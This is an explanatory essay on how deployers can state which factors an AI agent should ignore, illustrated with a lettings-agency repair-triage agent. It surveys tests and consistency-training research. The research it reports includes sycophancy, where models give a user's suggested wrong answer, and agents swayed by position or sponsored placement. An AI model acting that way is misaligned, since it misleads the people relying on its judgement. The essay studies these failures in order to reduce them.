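# Eliciting What Should Not Matter from the People Who Deploy AI Agents

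## What does it mean that something should not matter, and why ask the deployer?

An AI agent is a computer program that works through a task in several steps with little supervision. Most agents now in use are built on a large language model. They read text, choose a next step and act through other software, for instance by filing a form or placing an order. When an organisation gives an agent this kind of work, some features of a case should change what the agent does and others should not, and people who know the work can often tell which. Elicitation means drawing out what people know or want by asking them questions, showing them examples or watching what they do. Requirements engineers, the software specialists who find out what a system should do, have practised it for decades. Eliciting irrelevance is the narrower task of finding out from people what an agent should disregard.

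The designer builds or trains the model or agent. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work on a particular task, and usually has no expertise in AI. End users interact with the running agent or depend on what it does. One person can be both deployer and end user, such as someone who buys a household robot and gives it orders.

Suppose the manager of a lettings agency deploys an agent that reads tenants' repair requests and grades each one as emergency, urgent or routine. The technology company that trained the model is the designer, the manager is the deployer, and the end users are the tenants who write in and the office staff who book the plumbers. If asked, the manager would immediately say that a tenant's spelling should not affect the grade, and would say the same of the tenant's politeness and rent. Each of these is an irrelevance statement, which is a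 deployer's statement that a certain factor should not affect what the agent does, with the conditions under which this holds.

Something that should not matter can still be informative. Rent may help predict how urgent a repair is, since cheap flats tend to have older pipes, and an agent that learned from past repairs could pick this up. The manager may still want rent ignored, because two tenants with the same leak have the same claim on a plumber. The agent cannot learn from repair records whether the agency is willing to use rent, even if those records show that rent predicts urgency.

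The hour at which a tenant sends a message is a harder case than spelling, because it looks irrelevant but can matter. Tenants rarely report a loose door handle at 2 a.m., so a vague message at that hour ("water in the kitchen, please come") may signal an emergency. If the manager declares the hour irrelevant, the agent loses a useful clue. Declaring a factor irrelevant when it should matter is a false irrelevance. The opposite error, a missed irrelevance, happens when the manager doesn't think to mention politeness and the agent goes on grading rude tenants lower.

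### Ignoring a factor, leaving a thing alone, obeying a rule

When the manager wants the agent to ignore rent in grading a request, the instruction is about what goes into a decision. Two other instructions sound similar but are about different things. The manager also wants the agent to leave the rest of the tenant's record unchanged when it files the request, including the phone number, the deposit and the other open repairs. That instruction is about the agent's effects on the world. The rule that every report of a gas smell must get the top grade, whatever else the message contains, is about which outcomes are acceptable. The terms are easy to confuse because programmers call a condition that must always hold an "invariant", while "invariance" means that a given change to the input leaves the behaviour the same.

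The difference affects how to check the agent. One graded message is enough to reveal a breach of the gas rule. For the tenant's record, a checker compares the record before and after a single run. Checking whether rent matters takes two runs with the same message, sent once from a cheap flat and once from an expensive one. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a language model's answers can each look coherent alone, and that the fault appears only when someone compares related answers.

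The difficulty of specifying what an action leaves unchanged is called the frame problem, and it has a long literature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two actions, painting an object and moving it. A logician writes down that painting changes the colour and moving changes the position. These statements don't imply that an object keeps its colour when someone moves it, so the logician has to add that moving leaves colour unchanged and that painting leaves position unchanged. With M actions and N properties, this takes almost M × N extra statements. An office agent with 20 actions and 50 database fields would need close to a thousand.

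*On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter, 1995) addresses the same difficulty in software engineering. Programmers commonly specify a procedure by writing what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. This gives them no short way to say that the procedure changes only what it has to. The paper proposes listing, for each thing that can change, the only procedures that could have changed it. For example, a single line can state that a phone number changes only when someone runs the procedure for updating contact details, which rules out every other procedure in the system.

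This works because there is a safe default, which is to leave whatever nobody mentions as it is. There is no such default for irrelevance. If the agent ignored everything the manager had not listed, it would miss the ceiling that "has started to bulge" and the newborn in the flat with no heating, because no manager writes down every sign of urgency in advance. If it responded to everything the manager had not ruled out, spelling and politeness could affect the grade. Somebody therefore has to say which factors to ignore, or they will be an accidental result of the agent's training.

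### How far such factors sway agents

The closest parallel to the repair requests comes from medicine. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with ten physicians on triage, the sorting of patients by the care they need. For each written case, they decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient needed a visit, and whether to order a test or referral. The researchers also had the cases rewritten to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more colourful or more anxious, while trying to keep the clinical content the same. On the original texts, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority verdict 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. When the tone was colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.91.

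A patient who sounds more alarmed might be more ill, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict was the same for both versions. Averaged across the four kinds of rewriting, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B. The physicians' accuracy moved by only 0.8 points, but selecting cases this way nearly guarantees that, so the evidence is the models' losses. All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and a language model produced the rewrites, so the exact sizes of the losses may not carry over to newer agents reading real messages.

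Shopping allows cleaner experiments, because a researcher can rearrange a page without changing the products. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop showing eight products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 scenarios with random positions and random changes to prices, ratings and badges, then estimated how much each slot affects a product's chance of being bought. In their statistical model, each slot has a score *s*, the sum of a row score and a column score. If all eight products were identical, a slot's share of purchases would be exp(*s*) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all eight slots. If position had no effect, every slot would get 12.5%.

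For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row scored 1.224 and the second column 0.557, against zero for the bottom right corner. The slot in the top row and second column therefore gets about 5.9 times the corner's share (exp(1.781)), or roughly 27% against 4.5%. GPT-4.1 favoured the leftmost column instead, and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the two on the right. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, the effect did not shrink substantially. So putting an irrelevance statement in the agent's instructions may not be enough. Someone may have to test the agent against the statement, and perhaps retrain it.

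More recent models show the same weakness. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) had agents shop in nine mock marketplaces. In each task, exactly one product was best by the buyer's stated criteria. Each task came in a plain version and in a version with the devices that real marketplaces use to steer buyers. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of plain runs and 17.3% of steered ones. That gap overstates the effect of irrelevant factors, since one of the devices withholds part of the price until late in the purchase. A test of sponsored placement alone is better evidence of that effect. It reduced the rate at which GPT-5.6-Sol, set to low reasoning effort, bought the best product from 100% to 63.3%.

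Li and colleagues also asked for a product that did well on two preferences, such as a laptop with low weight and long battery life, and changed only which preference came first. Of the products it inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on the first-named preference in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the order reversed. The researchers count this as a priority the user never stated. But a human shop assistant might well have inferred the same priority, and only the person who made the request knows whether that inference was right.

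Other results are milder. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) audited hotel recommendations and found that hotels lower on the list did 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points worse on average than those in the first slot. Most models were nearly neutral about position, but one gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly at lower reasoning effort. The effects of politeness are also uneven. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared polite, neutral and rude versions of exam-style questions on three models. Models were usually slightly less accurate on the rude versions, but most of the differences were too small to separate from chance, and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant effect on any task.

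Irrelevant factors sway people too. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 30 people the same pairs of products as 17 models. Viewing order shifted the human choices by 4 points and small persuasive messages shifted them by 9.9, while the largest shifts among the agents, across order, price, ratings and messages, passed 90. A deployer has reason to worry about irrelevant factors, but cannot tell from published averages which ones will sway a particular agent in a particular setting. Finding out requires a test, and the tester has to know which factors to vary.

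### Why the designer cannot write the whole list

Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, argue for asking people outside the design team what should not matter. They write about robots, but their reasoning is general. Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what a particular person wants done, and designers do not know that beforehand. If a household robot has to fetch "my mug", whether the object is glass matters only if the robot's owner does not consider a glass one a mug. They conclude that end users are "uniquely positioned" to say what is irrelevant. Their end user is also a deployer, since that person owns the robot and sets its task.

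Philosophers reached a similar point through a wider reading of the frame problem, which asks how anyone manages to consider only what is relevant to a situation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a tea-cup out of a cupboard. If its job is to make tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but if its job is to clean the cupboard, the bare patch of shelf where the cup stood matters instead. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that anything could turn out to be relevant. Even if that is too strong, a company that sells one model to hospitals, shops and lettings agencies would have to foresee each customer's tasks and reasons.

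Cherep and colleagues wrote profiles for imaginary shoppers, including one who greatly values expert recommendations and another who does not trust them. A badge reading "highly recommended by leading" specialists is a reason for the first to buy but irrelevant to the second. In medicine, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which tests whether a patient's gender sways clinical decisions, first had to exclude cases such as ovarian and prostate cancer, where gender is plainly relevant. It is irrelevant to a sprained wrist, but telling the two kinds of case apart takes medical knowledge. The lettings trade has similar distinctions. An agency that sells some tenants a contract promising repairs within four hours may want the contract to count. Those tenants probably pay more, so the agency's manager would have to separate the contract from the rent.

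This argument gives a reason to ask deployers but does not show that they will answer well. Deployers may also know what ought to matter without knowing what actually sways the agent, and Peng and colleagues themselves warn that people are poor at spotting which feature caused a system to fail. Deployers do not always have the final say either, because the law forbids some distinctions regardless of what they prefer.

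A designer might reply that most of the list hardly varies from one customer to the next. Almost nobody wants an agent's factual answers to shift towards the user's opinions, or its choices to depend on which of two equal options came first. Such things can be settled once, in training, for everyone. Pres and colleagues treat sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever its user seems to believe, as a failure of invariance. They propose training that scores pairs of answers together and penalises the model if its answer changes when only the user's stated view differs. The same method covers paraphrased questions and several kinds of social bias. It has risks, and they cite an experiment in which consistency training made sycophancy worse. Progress in general ability also helps, without anyone having to list what should not matter. With every steering device switched on in Li and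 colleagues' general-retail marketplace, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of runs at low reasoning effort and 90.0% at high effort. But in a catalogue of 2,112 products, its success rate at high effort fell from 90.0% in the plain version to zero in the steered one.

The reply is right about much of the list, and asking the manager about every item would waste time. It makes sense for the designer to set the common irrelevances as defaults and for the deployer to correct and extend them. Some defaults need exceptions. Spelling should count when a language school uses an agent to mark essays, and politeness should count when a hotel uses one to review its staff's letters. Order normally doesn't matter, but a tenant who reports three faults may well put the worst one first. The deployer can also add factors that a designer would have no reason to think of, such as the agency's old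 property codes, which still carry the name of a landlord who sold up years ago. For some factors, neither default is safe. To decide what a 2 a.m. message means, a designer would need to know how many of the agency's tenants work nights, and whether the agency runs an emergency phone line that tenants with a burst pipe would ring instead.

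## What must an irrelevance statement contain before an agent can be tested or trained on it?

A new colleague at the lettings agency would understand that a tenant's politeness should not affect the grade, but this statement is too vague to test or train an agent on. It leaves open whether a message rewritten to be rude is still the same request, and whether one changed grade in fifty counts as a fault. The formal definition of invariance helps find these gaps, because whoever applies it has to decide what each symbol stands for.

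### From an equation to a rule about pairs

Pres and colleagues define invariance as

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for all *x*

In the equation, *x* is an input, such as a tenant's message and record. The agent is *f*, and *f*(*x*) is what it does with that input, here the grade it gives. A change to the input is written *g*. If *g* makes a polite message rude, then *g*(*x*) is the rude version, and the equation requires the agent to give both versions the same grade.

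Taken literally, this asks too much. "For all *x*" covers every message, including any in which the manager would want tone to count. The equals sign forbids even the smallest difference. And a single *g* describes one way of being rude, while tenants have many. Pres and colleagues also give a more flexible form, which is a rule about pairs:

if *R*(*x*₁, *x*₂), then *S*(*y*₁, *y*₂)

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are inputs, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the agent's outputs for them. *R* is a condition on the pair of inputs, and *S* is a condition on the pair of outputs. For sycophancy, *R* holds when two prompts ask the same question but reveal different user opinions, and *S* holds when the two answers mean the same thing.

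A score called φ (phi) records whether the agent kept the rule:

φ = 1[*R* → *S*] − 1

The arrow means "if … then", and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. So φ is 0 when the agent follows the rule and −1 when it breaks it. The agent breaks the rule only when a pair meets *R* but fails *S*. A burst pipe and a loose door handle do not meet *R*, so the agent can grade them differently without penalty.

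*S* can require that a change in the input produce a matching change in the output, rather than an identical output. Mathematicians call this equivariance. Suppose a tenant reports a leak, a dead lamp and a loose handle, and the agent grades how serious each fault is, in that order. If the tenant had listed the faults in reverse, the grades should come out in reverse too. The order of the list is still irrelevant to how serious each fault is, but a tester who demanded identical output would fail an agent that works properly.

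### The four parts

To decide whether a pair meets *R*, a tester has to know what differs between the two inputs, what they share and which inputs the rule covers. To decide whether the outputs meet *S*, the tester has to know what counts as the same behaviour. The deployer therefore has four things to supply. For politeness, the lettings manager might fill them in like this:

| Part | The manager's statement |
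|---|---|
| Factor that varies | How polite the message is, from courteous to insulting |
| What stays fixed | Every fact about the fault and the people in the flat, the hour of sending, and the tenant's record |
| What counts as the same, with its tolerance | The same grade. The wording of the reply may differ. Politeness may change the grade in at most 3 messages in 100 |
| Scope | Written repair requests from tenants, except messages that threaten staff |

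An irrelevance statement must list the facts that should stay fixed when the irrelevant factor changes. This is easy to overlook because some factors can be changed on their own. Rent, for example, is a number in a database, and a tester can replace it without touching anything else. But politeness runs through the whole message. Someone who rewrites "Please, please help, the baby is freezing" as a curt demand may leave out the baby, and the agent would then be right to lower the grade. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports many false alarms in tests that compare related inputs, most often caused by faulty changes to the input. With a list of fixed facts, the tester can check each rewritten message before using it.

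False alarms also come from comparing outputs badly. In the same study's question-answering task, 31% of them came from using a numerical similarity score to judge whether two answers meant the same thing. Agents' results can be compared more reliably because agents change the state of other software. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system. For example, two descriptions of the same task should lead to the same booked meeting, regardless of the agent's steps or the wording of its reply. The manager can likewise compare the grade on file.

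The manager can use the scope to handle the contract that promises some tenants a repair within four hours. Pres and colleagues describe rules under which behaviour stays the same within a class of cases and changes in a set way from one class to another. If *R* holds only between tenants with the same kind of contract, rent is irrelevant among those who bought the promise and among those who did not, but the agent can still treat the two groups differently.

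### Allowing for chance

Suppose a tester takes 200 repair requests, writes a polite and a rude version of each, and has the agent grade them all. The grades differ in 30 of the 200 pairs, or 15%. The tester cannot attribute all 30 to politeness, because a language model usually picks its words by a weighted random draw and may grade the same message differently on a second run. So the tester also submits 200 messages twice, unchanged, and the grades differ in 16 cases, or 8%. That leaves about 7 percentage points due to politeness. The inconsistency behind the other 8 points is also a fault, perhaps a worse one, but rewriting the rule about politeness would not fix it.

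Samples of this size leave an uncertainty of about 6 points either way, so the true effect of politeness could be between 1 and 13 points. The manager's tolerance of 3 points falls inside that range, so the test has not settled whether the agent violates the statement. If the same rates held in 2,000 pairs and 2,000 repeats, the range would shrink to roughly 5 to 9 points, which is entirely above the tolerance, and the test would show a violation. A tight tolerance therefore requires more testing. The direction of the changes also helps, because chance alone raises and lowers grades about equally often. If the rude version fared worse in 22 of the 30 pairs, that would be stronger evidence of an effect of politeness than an even split.

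Researchers who measure sycophancy similarly take how often a model gives a certain wrong answer when the user has suggested it, and subtract how often it gives that answer without the suggestion. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*. They also report how often the answers with and without the suggestion agree. After their training, the answers agreed more than 88% of the time for each of three models. Some of the remaining disagreement may be chance, for the same reason as in the lettings example.

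### Instructing and testing the agent

The easiest way to use a finished statement is to write it into the agent's instructions, including its scope. Allouah and colleagues' work on shopping agents showed that an instruction alone may not be enough, so the agent also needs to be tested on whether it follows the instruction.

Software engineers call this kind of test metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a way to check a program when nobody can readily say what its correct output is. The tester chooses some ordinary inputs, uses a rule to make a second version of each, runs the program on both versions and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. In the survey's example, a program that labels film reviews as positive or negative should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent"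 the same label. The method suits the manager because nobody has to decide the right grade for each of the 200 messages, as long as they know that both versions of a message deserve the same grade.

A metamorphic test of this kind has to be paired with an ordinary test of accuracy, because an agent that graded every request "urgent" would pass it. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) ran into a mild form of this problem in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. After training, one of their models answered D on more than half of all multiple-choice questions, so it appeared to resist hints that named other letters. Its tendency to follow hints placed just after the answer options seemed to fall by 54%, but a stricter count that corrected for the preference for D put the drop at 18%.

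Training has the same loophole, since a model can score well on consistency, φ, by giving one answer to everything. Pres and colleagues propose closing it in the same way, by maximising *L* + λφ. *L* measures how good the model's answers are individually, so such a model would score badly on it. φ is averaged over many pairs, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight consistency gets.

### Training on the statement

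The designer, who has access to the model's internals, usually does the training. The best-studied case is sycophancy. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods that start from pairs of prompts. The clean prompt is a plain multiple-choice question. The wrapped prompt is the same question plus a remark in which the user favours a wrong answer, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"

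One method, which other researchers had devised earlier, works on the model's outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and the designer stores the answer. The designer then fine-tunes the model, or trains it further on a small set of examples, until it tends to give the stored answer to the wrapped prompt. The training answers come from the model itself, so nobody has to write them. When Irpan and colleagues instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

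The other method works on activations, the numbers that a model computes for each piece of text at each of its layers on the way to an answer. Irpan and colleagues first tried overwriting these numbers by hand. They recorded the activations on the clean prompt and copied them in while Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, was reading the wrapped one. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. To make the effect permanent, they trained the model to minimise

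average over *t* and *l* of ‖*h*(wrapped) − *h*₀(clean)‖²

Here *t* is a position in the text and *l* is a layer. The activations of the model in training are *h*, and those of a frozen copy from before training are *h*₀. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between *h* and *h*₀. The average covers only the text at the end that both prompts share, because training on all positions proved unstable.

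To measure the result, the researchers inserted wrong suggestions into MMLU questions and counted how often each model avoided the suggested answer:

| Model | Before training | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
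| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The four open models gained between 9 and 15 points with either method. Gemini, which had the least to gain, improved by about 3 points with output training and hardly at all with activation training. Accuracy on the unaltered questions never changed by more than 2.5 points. Both methods also make models less likely to comply with disguised harmful requests.

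Output training has a weakness that Han and colleagues set out to remove. The stored answers date from before training, and a model can learn to imitate their surface without learning to disregard the suggestion. Their on-policy version, which trains the model on its own current answers, uses two copies of the model, a student that learns and a teacher that stays frozen. The student answers the wrapped prompt. The teacher, which gets the clean prompt, computes how likely it would have been to write each successive word of the student's answer. For the word at position *t*, the training signal is

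log(student's probability, wrapped prompt) − log(teacher's probability, clean prompt)

A large positive value means that the student favours a word much more than the teacher does, probably because of the user's suggestion. Training makes that word less likely. The student then writes new answers and the process repeats.

Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b on 14,222 pairs of prompts and tested them on 6,000 others. Averaged over the three, the models gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after training on stored answers and 8.1% after the on-policy version. Training on stored answers also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three tests of general ability by between 15 and 35 points, while the on-policy version kept them within about 7 points of their starting level. The on-policy version needs more computation because the model being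 trained has to write new answers at every step.

### When the factor did matter

None of these methods checks whether the factor is irrelevant. Suppose the manager wrongly declares the hour of sending irrelevant. The designer takes messages that arrived at 2 a.m., changes the time to 2 p.m., stores the grades and trains the agent to give the same grades at night. If the training works, the agent no longer treats "water in the kitchen, please come" as more alarming at 2 a.m. than at 2 p.m.

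Irpan and colleagues warned that a model might learn to ignore too much, and Gupta and colleagues measured this effect. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with four kinds of consistency training on 1,213 questions, each with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". Most of the hints were wrong, but about a fifth named the correct answer. Ideally, a model would learn to resist wrong hints and still use correct ones. To test this, the researchers gave each model either a correct or a wrong hint on questions it had answered incorrectly without one. Before training on activations, Llama followed 66% of the correct hints and 57% of the wrong ones. Afterwards, it followed 18% and 15%. The other methods gave similar results on both models, with correct hints losing about as much influence as wrong ones.

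This happens because the training rewards a model for giving the same answer with and without the hint, which it can do by ignoring every hint, good or bad. In terms of the four parts, the scope was too wide, because "ignore the user's suggestion" was a bad rule for a fifth of the cases. Gupta and colleagues tried to fix this by changing the stored answers, in one version using the answer key to keep the good hints effective. Both good and bad hints then kept more influence, but the model still did not learn to tell them apart. They cite a more promising experiment in which hints were right half the time and models were rewarded for correct answers rather than consistent ones. Those models kept the benefit of good hints. However, this kind of training requires someone who knows the correct answers, and consistency training was meant to avoid that requirement.

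The factor can be described too narrowly as well. During training, every hint came before the question. When the same hints came at the end of the prompt, training on activations removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong ones, compared with more than nine tenths in the original position. A designer who trains the lettings agent on messages that open with an insult may get an agent that still marks down tenants who close with one. Placing the training hints in several positions helped the output method at the end of the prompt, but on Llama it halved the effect at the start. These are small models answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and larger agents may do better. Still, the experiment gives the manager a reason to describe a factor in all the forms it takes, and to test for sensitivities that should remain as well as those that should be removed.

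### When the agent was already wrong

A correct statement does not guarantee a good result either. Consistency training teaches the agent to copy its own behaviour on the clean prompt, so it spreads that behaviour whether it is good or bad. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) report the finding, cited by Pres and colleagues, that such training can make sycophancy worse. They built sycophantic models by fine-tuning on arithmetic problems in which the user was always right and the model always agreed. The models then tended to confirm wrong answers too. Consistency training on activations raised the rate of sycophancy by a further 18.8 points on average, and only 2 of 20 runs lowered it. Training on outputs raised it by 10.0 points, but 7 of 20 runs lowered it, so that result could be chance.

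This does not contradict Irpan and colleagues, who started from ordinary models that mostly answered well when nobody had stated an opinion. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic even on the clean prompts, so the training reproduced the sycophancy. The starting model also mattered when they tested five further methods, in which a model generates its own training answers, for instance by choosing among several drafts. These methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the raw versions of Llama 3.1 but left it almost unchanged in the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Companies normally deploy instruction-trained models, so the manager's risk is probably smaller than the headline figure suggests.

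One of their experiments more closely resembles the manager's worry about rent. They taught models a false shortcut, that restaurant reviews mentioning "ambiance" tend to give a rating of three or four. Training on activations increased reliance on the shortcut by 9.5 points on average and training on outputs reduced it by 13.2 points, but neither change was consistent enough to rule out chance. The choice of what to match can also determine whether training helps. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B, which can start writing in a distressed tone when a user rejects its work up to twenty times in a row. Training on outputs nearly eliminated the distressed tone, while three methods that match the model's internal states all made it worse.

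Finding the clean prompt is a further difficulty for the lettings agency. A question without a hint is an obvious choice, but a message from an expensive flat is no cleaner than the same message from a cheap one. If the agent grades the first "urgent" and the second "routine", the statement that rent is irrelevant implies that at least one grade is wrong, but not which one. If the agent still grades sensibly with the rent blanked out, the designer can use that grade. Otherwise, somebody at the agency has to grade a sample of messages by hand.

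## Why do deployers leave irrelevant factors unmentioned?

The lettings manager can fill in the four parts for politeness only if somebody has thought of politeness. In an interview about the new agent, the manager might talk for an hour about burst pipes, plumbers' rates and the emergency phone line without mentioning tone, but would answer at once if asked about it. Requirements engineers use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but don't pass on.

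The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His argument, as Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *Knowns and Unknowns*, is that skilled people learn a great deal from experience that they cannot put into words. Requirements engineers use the term more broadly. In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi apply it to anything a customer knows but, for whatever reason, does not tell the analyst who asks the questions and works out the requirements.

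### Reasons for silence

*Context-Driven Elicitation of Default Requirements* (Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner, 2012) studies the assumptions people make when nothing suggests otherwise. It gives three main reasons why such an assumption goes unspoken. The speaker may think it is of no use to the analyst, may be reluctant to share it, or may not know they are relying on it. A fourth reason, from Polanyi, is that the speaker may be unable to put it into words.

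All four reasons could apply at the lettings agency. The manager may think it too trivial to mention that the old property codes no longer mean anything, but would say so if asked. If staff have been moving one large landlord's tenants up the queue for years, the manager has a motive not to bring up landlords at all and may answer a direct question evasively. People who read tenants' messages all day stop noticing bad spelling, so it doesn't occur to them that a machine might react to it. And an experienced manager can often tell whether a message describes a serious problem or just comes from a nervous tenant, without being able to say which parts they discounted. They would probably need to go through some real messages to show which parts those were.

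Whether deployers deliberately withhold a factor may also depend on who is asking. In *Trust in Requirements Elicitation*, Burnay and Snoeck (2017) assume that people need more trust in an analyst to disclose some things, such as business strategy, than to disclose others.

Ferrari and colleagues use a framework from earlier research that separates the points at which knowledge can get lost. The knowledge has to be relevant to the system. The customer has to have access to it, meaning they can use it in thinking or acting, be able to express it, and actually say it. The analyst then has to understand it. In one kind of failure, the customer has access to relevant knowledge but cannot express it properly and says something related instead. For example, the manager who cannot explain how to discount a nervous tone might say "just use common sense about how people write".

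The framework also sorts knowledge by who has it:

| Kind | Meaning | Example from the repair requests |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | The customer has passed it on to the analyst | The manager says that rent should not affect the grade |
| Known unknown | The analyst knows or suspects that the customer has the information, but has not heard it yet | The analyst has seen the four-hour repair contract and means to ask whether it should count |
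| Unknown known | The customer knows it and the analyst has no idea that it exists | The manager knows that the old property codes are meaningless |
| Unknown unknown | Neither of them knows it | The agent grades messages from the phone app lower than emails |

Tacit knowledge is the unknown known. The phone app is a slightly odd case because the manager would immediately say that it should make no difference, but has no reason to suspect that it does.

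### What interviews miss

Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner then asked which subjects people raise without prompting. For *What Stakeholders Will or Won't Say* (2014), they drew up a list of 30 topics with the help of requirements professionals and surveyed business people about how likely they would be to share information on each topic spontaneously. They put a similar question to students about social network sites. Burnay and Snoeck later picked out the topics people were most and least likely to raise. People were readiest to talk about why they needed the new system, their company's financial and IT strategy, who would use the system and from where, and the company's departments and history. They were least likely to bring up the users' rank, the relationships between users, best practices in the business, laws and standards, how they would measure the system's success, and specific facts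 about the customer.

An irrelevance statement depends on several of the neglected topics. One is the law, which forbids some distinctions outright. Another is how success will be measured, since someone who never says this has not given a tolerance either. A third is relationships, and a question about them might bring up the favoured landlord. On this evidence, a manager is more likely to volunteer the agency's history than any of these. However, the ranking is based on what people said they would do, and none of the twelve topics is about what a system should ignore.

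Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2014) point out in *An Exploratory Study of Topic Importance in Requirements Elicitation Interviews* that information can stay hidden when the customer thinks it unimportant and the analyst doesn't raise it either. To uncover it, the analyst needs some sign of where to ask, and Ferrari and colleagues think confusion is a good one.

The researchers simulated 34 interviews, in which one analyst talked to 18 people with ideas for new software. Eleven of these people were experts in fields such as medicine, art history and agronomy, and seven were software engineers. The researchers then collected 232 fragments of speech from the notes and recordings that the analyst had found ambiguous. He could make no sense of some, saw several meanings in others, and sometimes chose the wrong meaning. The researchers judged whether each ambiguity had helped bring out something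 new.

With the field experts, 84% of the ambiguities led to tacit knowledge, most of it about the field, and another 12% led to something that neither side had known. With the software engineers, the figures were 75% and 16%. The hidden facts could be quite basic. An art historian wanted software to help work out who had painted a picture. When the analyst asked what file format the archive photographs were in, it turned out that many of the important ones existed only on paper, which the art historian had not thought relevant.

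These percentages are weak evidence. Ferrari and colleagues judged the fragments themselves, using categories they had developed from the same interviews, and they warn readers not to generalise from the figures. Their method also works only if the customer says something connected with the hidden knowledge. If a manager never mentioned the property codes, the method would miss them, because there would be no confusing remark to draw attention to them.

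More contact with users does not necessarily solve the problem. Sporsem and colleagues studied DNV, a company that inspects ships for certification and was replacing the software its roughly 1,000 surveyors use. The developers had already held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, and they tested their designs with users every two or three months. The researchers interviewed nine people, including four developers and three surveyors, and spent over 80 hours following surveyors at work.

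Surveyors turned out to spend much of their day talking to the captain and crew, who can make it easy or hard to get into the ship's tanks. The surveyor and the captain plan the inspection together over drawings and checklists, sometimes on the surveyor's screen, so the software affects how well they get on. The developers knew nothing about this because the surveyors considered it informal and irrelevant to the developers. A deployer can easily misjudge what a developer would find useful, as the surveyors did.

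Developers can also assume that a detail doesn't matter when it does. DNV's old checklists marked newly added items in red, which someone who has never inspected a ship could mistake for decoration. When the company introduced a new system, the marking disappeared, and surveyors had to hunt for the new items in menus.

One surveyor decided within minutes of boarding to check the lamps certified for explosive atmospheres, and then made numerous other findings. He credited experience and a "gut feeling". Surveyors notice clues such as fresh paint, a tidy deck or a tense crew, and he said that people could learn this only through years of experience. Presumably he also ignores hundreds of details that tell him nothing, and could not list either those details or the clues. In interviews, surveyors simplified their work and left out details that the researchers later saw on board. The report covers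 only one company and gives no count of how many requirements the observation added, but surveyors had left these details out even after repeated consultation.

### Why irrelevance should be harder to mention than a need

These studies concern what a system should do and the setting in which it will work. None measured how often people volunteer what a system should ignore. The claim that people leave out irrelevant factors more often than they leave out needs is therefore an inference, though it has good grounds.

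A manager can identify most needs by tracing a repair request from the tenant's first message to the plumber's invoice. No comparable process identifies the things that should not matter, which include the tenant's surname, the length of the message, the day of the week and the make of phone. Burnay and colleagues met a similar difficulty when they considered how to record where a default assumption holds. A list of every case could be "virtually infinite", so they proposed recording the conditions under which it holds instead.

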